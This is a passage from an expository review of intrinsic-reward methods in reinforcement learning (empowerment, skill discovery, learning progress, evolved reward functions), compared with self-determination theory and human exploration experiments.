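Their method, variational intrinsic control, gives the agent a set of numbered options that at first mean nothing. Training repeats four steps:

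1. The agent picks an option, *z*, with probability *p*(*z* | *s*₀), where *s*₀ is the state it starts in.
2. It acts according to that option until the option ends, in state *s*_f.
3. A second network looks at the two states and estimates the probability, *q*(*z* | *s*₀, *s*_f), that the agent was following option *z*.
4. The agent receives the reward

$$r_{\text{int}} = \log_2 q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log_2 p(z \mid s_0)$$

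In one experiment, the agent had 30 options and picked each with equal probability. If the second network gives the option the agent picked a probability of 1, the reward is log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. If it gives that option a probability of one half, the reward is 3.91 bits, and if it gives all 30 options the same probability, the reward is zero. Having two options that lead to the same place therefore earns no more reward than having one. The agent learned to send its 30 options to different parts of the grid, even though the grid pushed it in a random direction after a fifth of its steps. The average reward also gives an estimate of empowerment, which is usually too low.

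Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied the same principle to simulated robots. Their method, usually called DIAYN, differs from variational intrinsic control in three main ways. Its guessing network uses every state the agent visits, rather than only the first and last. The agent also has to act as randomly as it can while keeping each skill recognisable, which pushes the skills further apart. And it always picks skills with equal probability. When Eysenbach and colleagues let variational intrinsic control learn which skills to pick, it mostly picked those that were already distinctive, so the others got no practice and it soon used only a handful.

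With no task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips, and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. On some standard tasks, one of the learned skills solved the task.

Falling over is on this list because DIAYN rewards skills for being recognisable, and a fall is as easy to recognise as a run. The reward includes no standard for how well the cheetah runs. This is an unusual kind of competence, though it may describe a toddler's reasonably well.

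Skill learning and empowerment are easy to confuse because both involve the same mutual information. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a hiker. She gains control over where she can go next by climbing to a peak from which many trails lead down, and she uses that control by walking down one of them. Methods such as DIAYN learn skills (the trails) from wherever the agent starts, while an agent that maximises empowerment looks for the states that give it the most control (the peak).

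In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine rewards for skill and empowerment. One policy learns distinguishable skills, and a second policy earns reward for reaching states from which those skills are most distinguishable. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight off enemies. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements each time it played, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on intrinsic rewards. It collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, it walled itself in with plants and tables when enemies came at night. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make complicated things.

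This is the best evidence so far that a reward for control can produce behaviour that looks competent. But the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. If they had included its health and hunger, the agent could have earned reward for controlling those precisely, for example by learning to make itself less healthy. The choice of what to include also changed how their simulated ant behaved. The ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there when empowerment was measured over its whole body and surroundings, but it went to a ball and learned to kick it in different directions when empowerment was measured over the ball's position.

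An agent can also score highly by doing something trivial, such as making tiny movements that the network can distinguish. In a related result, Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to later tasks, provided those tasks are equally likely to lie in any direction. In continuous worlds, however, a state can have unlimited empowerment and be almost no help with a later task. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are worth being able to make. The researchers made that decision in Crafter, but a theory of human competence would have to explain how people make it.

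### Impact and self-set goals

Other designers reward effects that the agent actually has. The method in *RIDE* (2020), short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, pays for actions that change the agent's surroundings a great deal:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\lVert \varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the features of two successive states. The agent learns these features with Pathak and colleagues' method, so they tend to leave out things it can't affect. The denominator is the one from the count bonus, so reaching the same state again earns less each time. Unlike a bonus for prediction error, the reward also covers effects that the agent expected.

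The formula doesn't compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The features will include the agent's position, because position helps to identify its own steps. The formula would therefore reward an agent for impact while it stands still on a moving walkway, since its position keeps changing. Empowerment avoids this mistake, because movement that happens whatever the agent does adds no bits of empowerment.

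None of these rewards involves trying to do something and succeeding, which requires a goal. Researchers call an agent *autotelic* if it sets its own goals, from the Greek for "self" and "end". In work on flow, the same word has a different meaning and describes an activity done for its own sake. Someone who sets herself the goal of running a marathon fits the first meaning, but if she dislikes every training run, her running doesn't fit the second.

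*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) describes RIG, a simple autotelic agent. RIG compresses camera images into short lists of numbers, makes up a new list as its goal, and practises reaching it. Its reward is minus the distance between the current list and the goal, so it might receive −3, then −2, then 0 when it reaches the goal. Comparing raw pixels would work badly, because two images can differ in many pixels and still show nearly the same situation. After practising on imagined goals, the agent can pursue goals that a person gives it.

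RIG picks its goals at random, so it may waste time on ones that are trivial or impossible. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, have the agent choose by learning progress instead. Their simulated robot arm has several kinds of goal, called modules, such as moving the hand or moving a particular cube. The agent tests itself from time to time and records each attempt as a success or a failure. It then chooses module *i* with probability

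$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where *N* is the number of modules, *LP* is the recent change in the success rate, and ε (epsilon) sets how often the agent chooses without regard to progress. Suppose there are four modules and ε is 0.2:

| Module | Change in success rate | Chance of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0 | 5% |
| Improving | +0.2 | 58% |
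| Impossible | 0 | 5% |
| Getting worse | −0.1 | 32% |

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a decline also becomes a positive number, so the agent goes back to skills it is forgetting. A pianist does something similar when she returns to a piece because she has become rusty. But the agent can choose only among the kinds of goal that its designers defined by hand.

### What the texts on competence say

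To judge which of these rewards represents competence, Deterding and colleagues went through the main books on self-determination theory from 1985, 2002 and 2017, and compared their definitions with the questionnaires. They found three ideas under the one word:

- *Effectance* is noticing that one's action has had an effect, intended or not.
- *Task performance* is noticing that one is doing well at something one meant to do, perhaps to a standard that takes skill.
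- *Capacity growth* is noticing that one's skills are becoming stronger or more numerous.

In 1985, Deci and Ryan took the idea of effectance directly from White. In their 2017 definition, they refer to the "expansion" of people's capacities and add that people who can't develop skills or understanding won't satisfy the need for competence. Yet Deterding and colleagues found only one item about growth in the general questionnaires they examined, on whether people have recently learned interesting new skills. Ryan helped write a newer questionnaire for video games that is meant to cover both performance and growth.

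Competence can be a broad concept without being a confused one, but video games suggest that the three ideas it covers, effectance, performance and growth, don't always occur together. Players enjoy lavish sounds and flashes in response to their actions even when they aren't playing well, which is effectance without performance. People report feeling very competent in games they are certain to win, which is performance without growth. Players of notoriously hard games such as *Dark Souls* describe the satisfaction of learning while their characters die repeatedly, which is growth without much performance.

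Lintunen and colleagues took the next step and looked for formulas that fit each idea. They used an earlier version of the analysis, which counted skill use as a fourth facet:

| Facet | More exactly | Reward or method that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | One's action has an effect | RIDE |
| Skill use | There is an opportunity to use a skill | Learning progress; variational intrinsic control |
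| Skill use | One is using a particular skill | DIAYN |
| Task performance | One does well at an intended task | RIG |
| Task performance | The task takes a certain level of skill | CURIOUS |
| Capacity growth | One's skills are getting stronger | Learning progress |
| Capacity growth | One has a wider range of skills | The playroom agent; variational intrinsic control |

Learning progress appears in the table twice and also drives CURIOUS, so a single formula covers part of three facets. Lintunen and colleagues take this as some support for treating competence as one need, but they see no clear way to relate effectance, doing well at a task, and widening one's range of skills. They also note that the formulas reveal abilities that the psychological theory assumes. An agent must be able to tell its own effects from other changes before it can feel effective, and to tell its skills apart before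 it can notice itself using one.

These matches show only that a formula resembles a definition in words, not that people work that way. Some are looser than others. The playroom agent widens its range of skills, but, as Lintunen and colleagues say, it isn't rewarded for doing so. Variational intrinsic control rewards an agent for having a wide range of skills, whereas the need is supposed to concern widening it. An agent that has mastered 30 distinct options earns the full 4.91 bits every time, even if it hasn't learned anything for a year.

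Formulas can also help decide how many needs there are. Some psychologists have proposed novelty as a basic need separate from competence, partly because people's answers to questions about the two form separate clusters. Deterding and colleagues point out that agents rewarded only for learning progress also seek novelty, because that is where they can make progress. The two clusters of answers might therefore come from one mechanism.

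### Why the easiest task wins, or never does

Deterding and colleagues also use a toy model to show that it matters which idea one chooses. Let *s*(*t*) be how well someone does at a task on attempt *t*, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. If competence means performance, her satisfaction is

$$C(t) = s(t)$$

If it means growth, her satisfaction is her improvement since the previous attempt:

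$$C(t) = s(t) - s(t-1)$$

For a task that she can learn, success rises quickly at first and then levels off. With their settings, a suitable curve is

$$s(t) = 1 - \frac{2\,(1-s(0))}{1+e^{0.2t}}$$

where *s*(0) is how well she does on her first try. Take an easy task that she can already do perfectly, a medium one with *s*(0) = 0.5, and a hard one with *s*(0) = 0.1:

| Satisfaction comes from | Task | After 1 repetition | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
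|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current success | Easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Medium | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | Hard | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Improvement | Easy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Medium | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| | Hard | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.018 |

If satisfaction comes from current success, the easy task is always best, and practice only brings her success on the other tasks closer to the same level. If it comes from improvement, the hard task is best and the easy one is worthless. A task she could never learn would be worthless either way. Improvement also runs out. After 15 repetitions of the medium task, she gains 0.010 per repetition, while a fresh task of the same difficulty would start at 0.050, so she should switch. Her total improvement on a task cannot exceed 1 − *s*(0), which is 0.9 for the hard task and 0.5 for the medium one.

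The hard task ranks first only because the model uses the same learning rate for every task. Suppose she learns the hard task ten times more slowly, at a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.2. Her first repetition then brings an improvement of only 0.009, and she would do better to repeat the medium task 15 times before turning to the hard one. This seems closer to how people approach a difficult skill, and it makes a medium challenge the best place to start.

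Self-determination theory holds that intrinsically motivated people seek *optimal challenge*, tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. In 1985, Deci and Ryan wrote that people prefer tasks at which they have less than an even chance of success. But in 2017, Ryan and Deci wrote that people should succeed at the vast majority of what they try, with occasional challenges at the limit of their abilities. In the toy model, a preference for challenge makes sense if competence means growth, but if it means performance, people should seek the easiest task available.

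When researchers vary the difficulty of a game, players tend to report feeling more competent as the game gets easier. Deterding and colleagues cite three such studies, published between 2013 and 2023. They also report that negative feedback on a demanding task doesn't seem to make people feel more competent, which Ryan and Deci themselves found puzzling. But when people choose freely, they often pick very hard tasks and keep going through repeated failure. In early studies of optimal challenge, researchers measured which tasks people chose and how long they spent on them, and took the results as support for the theory.

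Deterding and colleagues suggest that the two groups of studies measured different things. People will rate easy tasks higher on a questionnaire that mostly asks whether they did well, while their choice of task may reflect how much they expect to improve. This is plausible, but the results may also differ because the studies used different tasks and because the people who stick with very hard video games aren't a random sample. Those players may also play for the atmosphere, or to tell their friends they finished.

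Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure, so better data alone won't settle the question. A 2015 meta-analysis found that studies had measured challenge in ways too different to combine. In 2023, Deterding and Cutting ran a large experiment with games whose results seemed to contradict the theory. They concluded that the theory was too vague to test severely, since a defender could always say that none of the difficulty levels had been optimal. A formula for optimal difficulty would rule out that defense. Language apps and games also already set difficulty automatically for very large numbers of people, so their designers have to choose some formula even if psychologists don't supply one.

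Treating competence as growth, however, would exclude a pianist's enjoyment of a simple tune she mastered in childhood from intrinsic satisfaction. Ryan and Deci wrote in 2017 that "positive feelings that come from overlearned mastery are not intrinsic satisfactions". That view fits the improvement formula exactly.

### What about autonomy and relatedness?

Even a perfect formula for competence would cover only one of the three basic needs. Autotelic agents choose their own goals, but that isn't enough for autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense. The anxious freelancer lacks autonomy even though she may have set all her own deadlines. Choosing goals isn't required for autonomy either, since the willing apprentice has it without having set any of hers.

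The CURIOUS agent chooses among goals, but it cannot represent whether it is choosing willingly or under pressure. It would learn just as much from a fixed list of the same goals, whereas a person could learn much less if the choice were taken away.

Empowerment measures the options a person has, but not how she regards the one she takes, which is what autonomy depends on. A nun who has chosen to live in an enclosed convent has few places to go but may feel that her life is entirely her own. A teenager with a phone, a car and money may feel that everything she does is for somebody else. Another reason empowerment can seem like a measure of autonomy is that locking someone in a room reduces both. Salge and colleagues include being free rather than imprisoned among the preferences they hope empowerment can explain.

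Psychologists have modelled parts of self-determination theory. Deterding and colleagues mention two models from 2019, one of how intrinsic goals become extrinsic, and another of how motivation in a particular situation interacts with a person's general motivation. For autonomy, they suggest starting from neuroscientists' computational models of the *sense of agency*, the feeling that one is causing one's own movements. They add that this work mostly concerns immediate actions. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger knows that he is moving his own arm, but a model of the sense of agency wouldn't register that he doesn't want to.

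A model of autonomy would at least have to represent conflict between motives. A programmer could give an agent several value functions and measure how often their highest-valued actions differ. An agent whose value functions all favoured the same action would be a little like someone with integrated reasons for what she does, while one that followed a single value function against the others would be more like someone driven by guilt. This measure would capture inner conflict but not outside pressure. It would also count an agent with only one value function as perfectly autonomous, because there would be no other value function to conflict with it.

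Relatedness has even less of a counterpart. An agent alone on a grid has nobody to feel close to. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends empowerment to agents that interact, but it still measures influence, which is different from closeness. A playground bully can have plenty of influence over other children without feeling close to them, and a person can feel close to someone whose behaviour she can't change.

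Ji and colleagues note that other researchers have used empowerment as an objective for agents that assist people. Such an assistant might earn reward for unlocking a door for someone, giving her more options. This is closer to caring about another person than maximising its own influence would be, but it represents only one side of the relationship. The assistant gains nothing from being helped in return, and its reward would be the same if the person had no idea it was there. Deterding and colleagues say that researchers who build competence-seeking agents have only just begun to study social motives, and describe the work on both needs as "really just beginnings".

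## Do people explore as these computed rewards predict?

Researchers have tested some of these reward formulas on human behaviour. They let people choose freely in a game, calculate the reward each formula would assign to each option, and check which formula best predicts the choices.

In model fitting, a model scores each option from the person's record so far, for example by how fast she has been improving at it, and turns the scores into probabilities of choosing each option. Researchers then adjust the weight on each score until the model gives the highest possible probability to the choices she made. A positive weight on learning progress means that she tended to choose activities where she was making progress. A model with more weights can fit almost any set of choices slightly better, so researchers usually penalise models for extra weights.

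### Learning progress

In an early test, reported in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space*, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) let volunteers choose among 64 short games, then asked how much they had improved at some of the games. Their answers were unrelated to which games they had picked (*r* = −0.06) and to how much they had actually improved (*r* = 0.10), but closely related to how well they had played (*r* = 0.58). The volunteers seem to have mistaken doing well for getting better. Few of them improved much anyway, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of learning progress.

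In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues instead calculated progress from people's answers. Their 382 online volunteers each received a flat fee of one dollar and made 250 choices among four families of cartoon monsters. After choosing a family, a volunteer saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. The monsters' appearance determined the food in three families, but in the fourth the food was random, so there was nothing to learn. The researchers told about half the volunteers to learn as much as they could for a test, and gave the others no goal.

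| Monster family | Share of choices, told to learn | Share of choices, no aim |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and determines the food | 21% | 33% |
| Two features vary, one matters | 19% | 21% |
| Two features vary, both matter | 23% | 22% |
| Food is random | 37% | 23% |

The volunteers preparing for a test spent more time on the impossible family than on any other. Those given no goal tended to choose the easiest, although nearly a third of them mastered all three learnable families.

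Ten and colleagues compared four models. One chose at random, one used only each person's recent success rate, one used only learning progress, and one used both. The model with both fit best for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others. The fit was still loose, since the model's reported scores imply that it gave the family a person chose a probability of about 0.38 on average, compared with 0.25 for random choice.

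The weights on learning progress are weaker evidence than the comparison of models. On a scale from −1 to 1, they averaged only 0.06 in the group told to learn and 0.08 in the other. They also varied widely, so many people must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave activities where their performance was changing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people keep track of progress, but not that they generally seek it. Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong.

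Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a more consistent preference. They asked 55 adults to guess where a cartoon character would reappear from behind a hedge, with no reward for correct guesses. People could switch at any time between three characters, each with its own pattern of hiding places. An increase of one standard deviation in learning progress lowered the odds of leaving a character by about 12%. When people did switch, novelty affected their choice of character more than expected progress did, though novelty's effect faded as the game went on.

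The two experiments measure slightly different things. Poli and colleagues count a rise in errors as negative progress, so their formula predicts that someone who is getting worse will leave. Ten and colleagues ignore the direction of the change, so their formula gives that person a reason to stay. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) defend Ten and colleagues' approach against a later review by Poli's group. They draw on results from machine learning, which can show that a formula is useful but not that people follow it, and they call for new experiments to distinguish the two formulas.

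Ignoring the direction of change also counts chance differences as progress. Ten and colleagues compare a person's success rate on the first ten of their last fifteen guesses with the rate on the last nine. In the random family, where there is nothing to learn, luck alone would make those two rates differ by about 14 percentage points on average, so the person would seem to be making some progress. They would seem to make none on an activity they had mastered perfectly.

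Infants are useful to test because they can't be trying to please an experimenter or finish a task. In a 2020 study, Poli and colleagues showed infants sequences of events that followed a learnable but imperfect pattern. The infants tended to keep looking while the sequence was still informative and to look away when they had little left to learn from it. This fits the idea that sensitivity to learning begins early. But the infants could only look or look away, so the study doesn't show that they would seek out something to learn from.

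### Progress that nobody can see

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tested whether people choose goals based on progress that doesn't show in their success rate. In their game, 175 students chose which of six potions to make and then guessed the recipe. Some potions had 12 possible recipes and others had 24. A student who has tried nine of 12 recipes without success has made no progress by the usual measure, improvement in success rate, but she has only three left to test.

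All five of the researchers' models included the student's success rate. The model that added hidden progress best described about 63% of students, and one that also accounted for connections between recipes best described another 22%. The model with ordinary learning progress best described only 12%. Students mostly chose potions they hadn't yet got right and favoured those with fewer recipes left to try.

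The game put ordinary learning progress at a disadvantage as a predictor, because a student could go from always failing to always succeeding in a single attempt. A dislike of leaving a job unfinished could also explain the result, since it would lead to much the same choices, especially near the end. Molinaro and colleagues checked that a general habit of repeating choices didn't explain their result, but wanting to finish is a more specific motive. Ryan and Deci count satisfaction at having reached a goal as a separable outcome, so the same pattern of choices could be intrinsically or extrinsically motivated in their sense.

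Eight students kept making the same few potions they had already mastered instead of trying new recipes. They did very well when they could choose what to make, but worse when the researchers tested them on every potion. A reward for progress of either kind would have led them to try other potions, though eight people are too few to support a strong conclusion.

### People and the noisy television

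*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann et al., 2008) found that people's choices in a reward-learning task fitted a model that gave unfamiliar options a higher starting value. The size of this bonus correlated with activity in the brain's reward network. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu et al., 2021) found that a preference for rarely visited places better explained how people searched for a goal than surprise, uncertainty or random exploration did.

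In many tasks, these rewards would lead people to the same places, so Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built something like a noisy television into their task. The analysis covered 57 people, who moved between images by clicking one of three buttons under each. They had to find a goal five times and knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. One button on the way led into the equivalent of the noisy television, a set of 50 images. There, two of the three buttons brought up another of the 50 at random, and the third led out.

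The researchers had designed the task so that, in practice, everyone would find the same goal every time. It was worth 2 francs to some people and 4 to others. People who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one, and they spent much of their time among the random images. Their searches got no shorter over the four remaining rounds. People who had found the 4-franc goal searched less, but some still spent time among the random images even though no goal was worth more.

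An agent rewarded for information gain would eventually stop returning to the random images, as it would with static, while a novelty-seeking agent would keep going back. Modirshanechi and colleagues compared rewards for novelty, information gain and surprise with a model that had no intrinsic reward, and novelty did best in all three payment groups. The novelty model predicted people's next clicks correctly a little over 40% of the time in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with a third for guessing. More than half the participants could draw the whole route to the goal afterwards, so the wandering wasn't simply a failure to learn the layout.

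Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their participants to people scrolling endlessly through social media, but these participants were looking for money, which may matter. In Ten and colleagues' study, the volunteers who spent the most time on the random monsters were also pursuing a goal that someone else had set, while those with no goal spent slightly less than an equal share of their time on them. Poli and colleagues' participants, who had nothing to gain, liked the most random character least. Perhaps people put up with noise mainly when they think it might hide something they want. But that doesn't explain the people who had already found 4 francs, and the three tasks differed in many other ways.

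### Empowerment in an alchemy game

The largest study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed data from 29,493 people who were already playing the game *Little Alchemy 2* for fun. They made about 4.7 million attempts to combine elements. Players start with earth, fire, water and air. Combining earth and fire makes lava, and later combinations make things like humans and cookie dough. The game has 720 elements in total. Players aren't paid and can stop whenever they like.

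Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of other elements a player can make by combining it with something. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. This count is simpler than the measure in bits, but it still reflects how many options an element gives the player. Players can't know these numbers in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them from the meanings of the elements' names and from parts of the game.

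The researchers compared each choice with a random alternative that the player could have tried. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38, and a preference for elements the player had rarely used had a weight of 0.22. Players tended to reuse elements they had just tried, partly because the game leaves these on the screen. Empowerment still predicted choices after the researchers accounted for this tendency.

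Expected success is a more serious alternative explanation, because a combination that makes nothing can't be empowering. In one check, the researchers matched each choice with an alternative that had the same result, success or failure. Empowerment still predicted choices, but with a weight of only 0.08. That analysis used the game's true combinations rather than the networks' estimates, so this weight isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. Still, much of the original effect may come from players trying combinations that seemed likely to work.

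The researchers also looked at when players stopped. Players were more likely to continue after making empowering elements and less likely to after recent successes as such. Of these studies, this comes closest to the free-choice measure, since players could leave at any time and had nothing to gain by staying. But an empowering element also makes it easier to discover more elements, so players may have stayed to make discoveries rather than to have more options.

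Brändle and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on what the elements meant by making two smaller versions of the game and paying people for each new element. Both versions had the same underlying combinations, but one kept the ordinary pictures and names, while the other used scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Vode" and "Flut". In the ordinary version, 97 people averaged 466 attempts and again favoured empowering elements. In the scrambled version, 98 people averaged 159 attempts and showed no such preference.

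The scrambled version suggests that people need general knowledge to judge which things will give them more options. Another possible explanation is that life and humans interest players more than most elements do, regardless of what players can make with them, and scrambling the pictures removes that interest too.

### Children, adults and agents in one world

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, the survival game described earlier. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to twenty minutes, with no aim and no score. They also trained agents for a million steps each. Some agents earned reward for visiting a wide variety of states, and others for reaching unfamiliar ones. A third group, the controls, earned reward for the game's achievements, such as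 making a pickaxe.

The adults explored further than both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agent on every measure. The children did about as well as the agents rewarded for unfamiliar states, and covered more of the map. However, people already know what trees and axes are for, so their lead may come as much from this knowledge as from better motives.

Adults who earned more achievements also scored higher on variety of states, information gain and empowerment. In children, the link with information gain was weak. But these correlations are little evidence of motives. Lidayan and colleagues calculated a player's empowerment by adding up her influence in all the states she had experienced, so someone who got further in the game would tend to score higher whatever she was trying to do. They also didn't train any agents to maximise empowerment, because the calculation was too demanding, so they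 couldn't make the most important comparison, between those agents and people.

Children who talked to themselves about goals ("I need meat!") tended to earn more achievements in the game. The correlation was strong (*r* = 0.80) but came from only ten children, and those who were already absorbed in the game may have had more goals to talk about. If the correlation holds in a larger sample, it would favour models in which people set goals over those in which they only follow a bonus.

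### What a good fit leaves open

Each of these comparisons can show only that a model does better than the others tested. Brändle and colleagues, for example, say that players who set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell, might produce similar patterns. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their model, which has about 30 adjustable numbers, as a way to summarise thousands of actions, and say they can't confidently claim that it reflects the real mental process.

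The agents in Crafter show that inferring reward from behaviour can go badly wrong. The researchers programmed one group with a reward for variety, yet by their own measure, those agents visited a less varied set of states than the other trained agents did. This is probably because the reward used every detail of what the agents observed, while the measure grouped similar states together. Anyone who inferred the agents' reward from that measure would have got it wrong, and an inference about a person can't be checked by looking up their reward function.

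A model that accurately predicts someone's choices might still not describe intrinsic motivation in Ryan and Deci's sense. Someone may keep scrolling because she enjoys it, because she is afraid of missing something, or because she has stopped paying attention. A model with a novelty bonus could predict her scrolling equally well in each case.

Some of the studies included brief questions about feelings. Ten and colleagues' volunteers said they were more interested in the activities they had spent more time on, but they gave these ratings afterwards and may have inferred their interest from their choices. Poli and colleagues' participants most liked the character that was moderately unpredictable. According to Lidayan and colleagues, Melnikoff and colleagues found that adults maximised empowerment and that empowerment was associated with a feeling of flow. This finding comes closest to joining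 the two traditions, but flow doesn't require autonomy. None of these studies reports how free or pressured people felt.

Ten and colleagues suggest that being told to learn helped people because they still had autonomy in how to do it, and take this as support for self-determination theory. But both groups were equally free to choose among the monsters, so the experiment can't show what that freedom contributed.

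### A study that would join the two traditions

A better test would vary whether people can choose what to explore while keeping the computed rewards as similar as possible. Half the volunteers would choose among the monster families as before. Each of the others would be given the same sequence of families and monsters as one of the choosers. The researchers would calculate learning progress separately for each person, since two people can learn at different rates from the same monsters.

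During the game, the volunteers would say how much they were enjoying it and whether they felt free or pressured. They would also give separate ratings of how well they were doing and how much they were improving. Deterding and colleagues found that experiments on competence don't consistently check whether people's skills have grown, but this game would record that automatically. Afterwards, the researchers would give each volunteer a free-choice period, as in Deci's experiments, and time how long she kept playing.

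If learning progress is all that matters, people who make the same progress should enjoy the game equally and return to it equally often, whether or not they chose the monsters. Self-determination theory predicts that people without a choice will lose interest, even if they learn just as much. The experiment could also be run with agents, and Lintunen and colleagues call for tests of their formulas in both people and machines. Two copies of an agent that received the same monsters and rewards, and learned from them in the same way, would end up with the same preferences, even if only one of them had chosen the monsters.

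## Why would evolution or a designer build in intrinsic rewards?

People chose all the intrinsic reward formulas described so far, usually because the formulas resembled curiosity or competence. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead used a computer to search thousands of reward functions for the one whose agents did best at a separate goal, such as eating. If the selected function rewarded playing or exploring, that would help explain why animals evolved to find these activities rewarding, and why an engineer might want a machine to do so too.

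Barto traces part of the idea to the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who asked why people value anything other than successful descendants if those are all that counts in evolution. An engineer could likewise ask why she should reward a machine that she wants to win games for anything but winning.

### A search over reward functions

The framework needs an agent, meaning one particular learning program with its own memory and settings. It also needs a set of reward functions the agent could use, a range of environments with a probability for each, and a *fitness function* that scores a whole lifetime. Fitness stands for reproductive success in an animal, or for whatever the designer wants from a machine. The optimal reward function is then

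$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here *F*(*h*) is the fitness of one life history, *h*. The inner average is over the histories that agent *A* might have in environment *E* if it learns from the reward function *r*_A. The outer average is over environments drawn from the distribution *P*. The formula gives the reward function in the set *R*_A that yields the highest average fitness.

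One search therefore runs inside another. In the inner search, the agent looks for a good policy during its life, learning only from its reward signal. The outer search compares reward functions by the fitness they produce. Natural selection does this in nature, and in these experiments a program did it by trying the reward functions one by one.

The set always includes functions that reward only fitness itself, so by definition the optimal function can't do worse than those. The experiments had to test whether any other function does better and, if so, what it rewards.

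The first experiment used a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions changed between lives but not within one. Fitness went up by one on each step when the agent wasn't hungry, which happened only just after it ate. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one gave the agent less reward when it was thirsty than when it wasn't. The best penalty for thirst was small, at 0.04 per step when the agent was also hungry. Some functions rewarded the agent so much for not being thirsty that it didn't eat often enough.

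These reward functions could depend on hunger and thirst but not on location. The search found that water helps, which was true in every lifetime, but each agent still had to learn where its own food and water were because the locations varied between lifetimes.

### Two boxes

The second experiment used the same grid with boxes in two of the four corners, which gives six possible arrangements. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens one, it stays half open for one step, and the agent has to eat on that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing on each step, and then it contains food again. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats.

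Singh, Lewis and Barto tested about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of both boxes. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. They meant the second condition to imitate a childhood in which an animal can play but can't yet do anything that counts towards fitness.

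A fuller account, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), lists the best functions:

| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
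| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best reward function gave a hungry agent a positive reward for opening a box. When food appeared only in the second half, the best function gave a hungry agent −0.01 on the step when a box was half open and −0.05 on every other step. The agent learns from the difference between these rewards, even though both are negative. If it opens a box once every ten steps, it averages −0.046 per step instead of −0.05. Nothing else affects its reward during the foodless half, so it learns where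 the boxes are and keeps opening them. When the food arrives, it starts eating at nearly its full rate. An agent with the fitness-based function receives −0.01 on every step of the first half whatever it does, so it begins to learn the value of opening boxes only when there is food in them.

The best functions also gave more reward for eating when both boxes were open, and agents using them ran back and forth between the two. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other one is usually shorter, so alternating brings more food than waiting. Agents with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box. Other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

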